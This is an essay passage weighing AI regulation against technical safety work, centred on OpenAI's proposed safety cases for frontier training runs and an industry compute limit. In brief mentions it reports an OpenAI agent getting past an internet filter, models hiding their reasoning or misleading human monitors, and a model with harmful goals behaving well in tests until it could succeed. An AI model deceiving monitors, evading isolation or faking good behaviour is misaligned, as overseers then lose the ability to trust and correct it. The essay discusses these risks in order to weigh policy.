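On 28 September 2026, eight days after one of its agents got past an internet filter, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers, itself included, should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

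The Chinese journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes OpenAI's safety procedure for training runs. The team responsible for a run writes the safety case, and a colleague from outside the team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review both documents, and any one of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody answers a high-priority alert in time. Auditors get enough access to check the claims, and OpenAI publishes its findings after investigating a serious incident.

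These rules restrain training, but The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they cover only reinforcement learning, not use of the finished model inside or outside the company. Zvi thought the full list would be far better than existing practice but would not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempted escape as an incident even when the safeguards stopped it.

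OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company had begun using safety cases by 18 November and that its new requirements were slowing releases. The company also conceded that it could not yet fully rely on its models' alignment to prevent harm during training, so it relied heavily on isolating them from the internet. No outsider has confirmed how strict the reviews are, and the leaders with veto power all work for OpenAI.

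*Safety Cases for Frontier AI* argues that safety cases could be used for both self-regulation and government regulation. OpenAI's procedure would become outside intervention if a law let a regulator reject the safety case, much as British law does for oil platforms.

Technical work could also show an authority when to lift a restriction, as the list of repairs did for the 737 MAX. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a partial equivalent for AI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Developers would agree not to exceed a common limit until researchers reached a specific milestone in monitoring what models do.

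Pachocki would base the limit partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to InfoCom, he admitted that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures. When Sam Altman and Greg Brockman expanded the proposal on 30 November, they did not say who would enforce it.

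### When one effort weakens the other

A safety case can also make people complacent. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because those who prepared it assumed that a plane with thirty years of service was safe anyway. Developers who had released many models without a disaster could easily make the same assumption.

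Confidence in technical fixes might also reduce support for a law, and confidence that a law is coming might make researchers and companies try less hard. MIRI described Washington and the industry as deferring to each other, which would fit both effects. In the risk model, a campaign that raised *p* from 30% to 40% would have no net effect if it also made people relax so much that *d* fell from 10% to about 3%. Research that doubled *d* to 20% would have no net effect if *p* fell to about 13%. These drops are large, so a mild loss of urgency would cancel only part of the gain.

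Hearing about a technical fix can lead people to do more about a problem rather than less. In 2016 Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz reported that Germans who learned of a proposal to cool the climate by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere bought more carbon offsets in an experiment than those who didn't, apparently because the proposal alarmed them. Research that makes AI look safer may not have the same effect.

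The companies have not used their own safety work as a reason to oppose all regulation. Lehane (2026) wrote on OpenAI's behalf in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company wanted mandatory national safety requirements. A few days later, Altman said that OpenAI need not wait for legislation before working on safety (Los Angeles Times, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Because OpenAI would help shape any law, these public statements are weak evidence of how hard it would fight a strict one.

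### The case for putting law first

A safety technique protects people only if developers use it. If a method halves the risk from a company that accounts for a quarter of the total risk, *d* rises by only 12.5 points. A law can make every company use the method, or stop those that refuse. MIRI argues for a universal law because a single uncontrolled project anywhere could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

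Research may also be too slow. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, citing an Axios report, says that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic doubt whether the companies can safely release their most capable unreleased models. Some of those models had reportedly hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations that satisfied human monitors. If so, models are becoming harder to monitor just as OpenAI proposes to make monitoring the condition for going further.

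Finally, developers have to test safety methods on models too weak to cause a catastrophe, and then rely on them for models that could. Researchers disagree about how often the methods would then fail. Crash tests predict how well a car will protect people because they resemble real crashes in the ways that matter. But a model with harmful goals might behave well in every test and act on those goals only once it could succeed, in which case years of good results would be weak evidence of safety. Anyone who thinks this likely should expect *d* to stay small however much people spend on research, and should want a law that stops anyone from building models that could cause a catastrophe.

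### The case for putting direct work first

Direct work helps even if the campaign for a law fails. The starting numbers give a 70% chance that effective intervention doesn't happen, and in that case the only protection is what developers and researchers have already done. A company can also adopt a better monitoring method next week without needing 60 votes in the Senate.

Even a successful halt would not solve the technical problem of making advanced AI safe. If governments stopped frontier training for ten years and nobody worked on safety, they would face much the same danger when the halt ended, perhaps with cheaper chips and better algorithms. A government that wanted to lift the halt safely would still need safety research.

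The main weakness of this case is that safety research can also speed up AI development. Chen and colleagues built a loop in which agents propose a method, train a model and check the score. The same loop would probably work at least as well for raising capabilities, because those are easier to measure than safety. Safer models are also easier to sell, which brings in money for the next training run. A researcher should therefore ask whether a project would still look useful if every developer adopted it and then moved faster.

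Evaluations, audits, chip verification and independent review of safety cases are the best-supported options under both the argument for outside intervention and the argument for direct work. They help careful developers now and give an authority something to act on later. For people able to do such work, it is a safer choice than campaigning alone or doing research that only a frontier developer could use.

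### How skills and position change the answer

The model compares the value of adding a point to *p* with that of adding a point to *d*, but few people could add equally to both. An experienced legislative aide might improve a bill next month but would need years of training to do useful technical research. With the starting numbers, switching to technical research would do as much good only if the aide could raise *d* by about two-thirds as much as they could have raised *p*.

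For machine-learning researchers, automation changes which direct work is worth doing. If agents can search for training methods at $4 an hour, a person doing the same search adds less each year. Chen and colleagues expect people to choose or build the tests and refine what the agents find. Bowkis and colleagues would also have people judge what a body of evidence proves, the task on which they think agents are least trustworthy.

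Employees of frontier developers have information and influence that outsiders lack. They can write a dissent to a safety case, refuse to sign off on a training run or report a danger to a regulator. If they resign, they gain public credibility but lose most of their inside access. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, chose to resign and speak out. Zvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes his view that the problem is the companies' culture, which lies deeper than specific rules or new laws. Outsiders can hardly change a company's culture directly, so employees who share his view have some reason to stay, provided their managers listen.

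Someone with no technical or legal training can still vote, give money or organise neighbours. Campaigning will usually suit them better than direct work, although a donor can fund either.

Timing also matters. The Congress that begins in January 2027 needs staff who already understand AI, and if a warning shot comes, legislators will use whatever draft bills exist. A student who graduates in 2030 will be too late to write those drafts but might be in time to work for the agency they create, which will need people who can find the flaws in a safety case.
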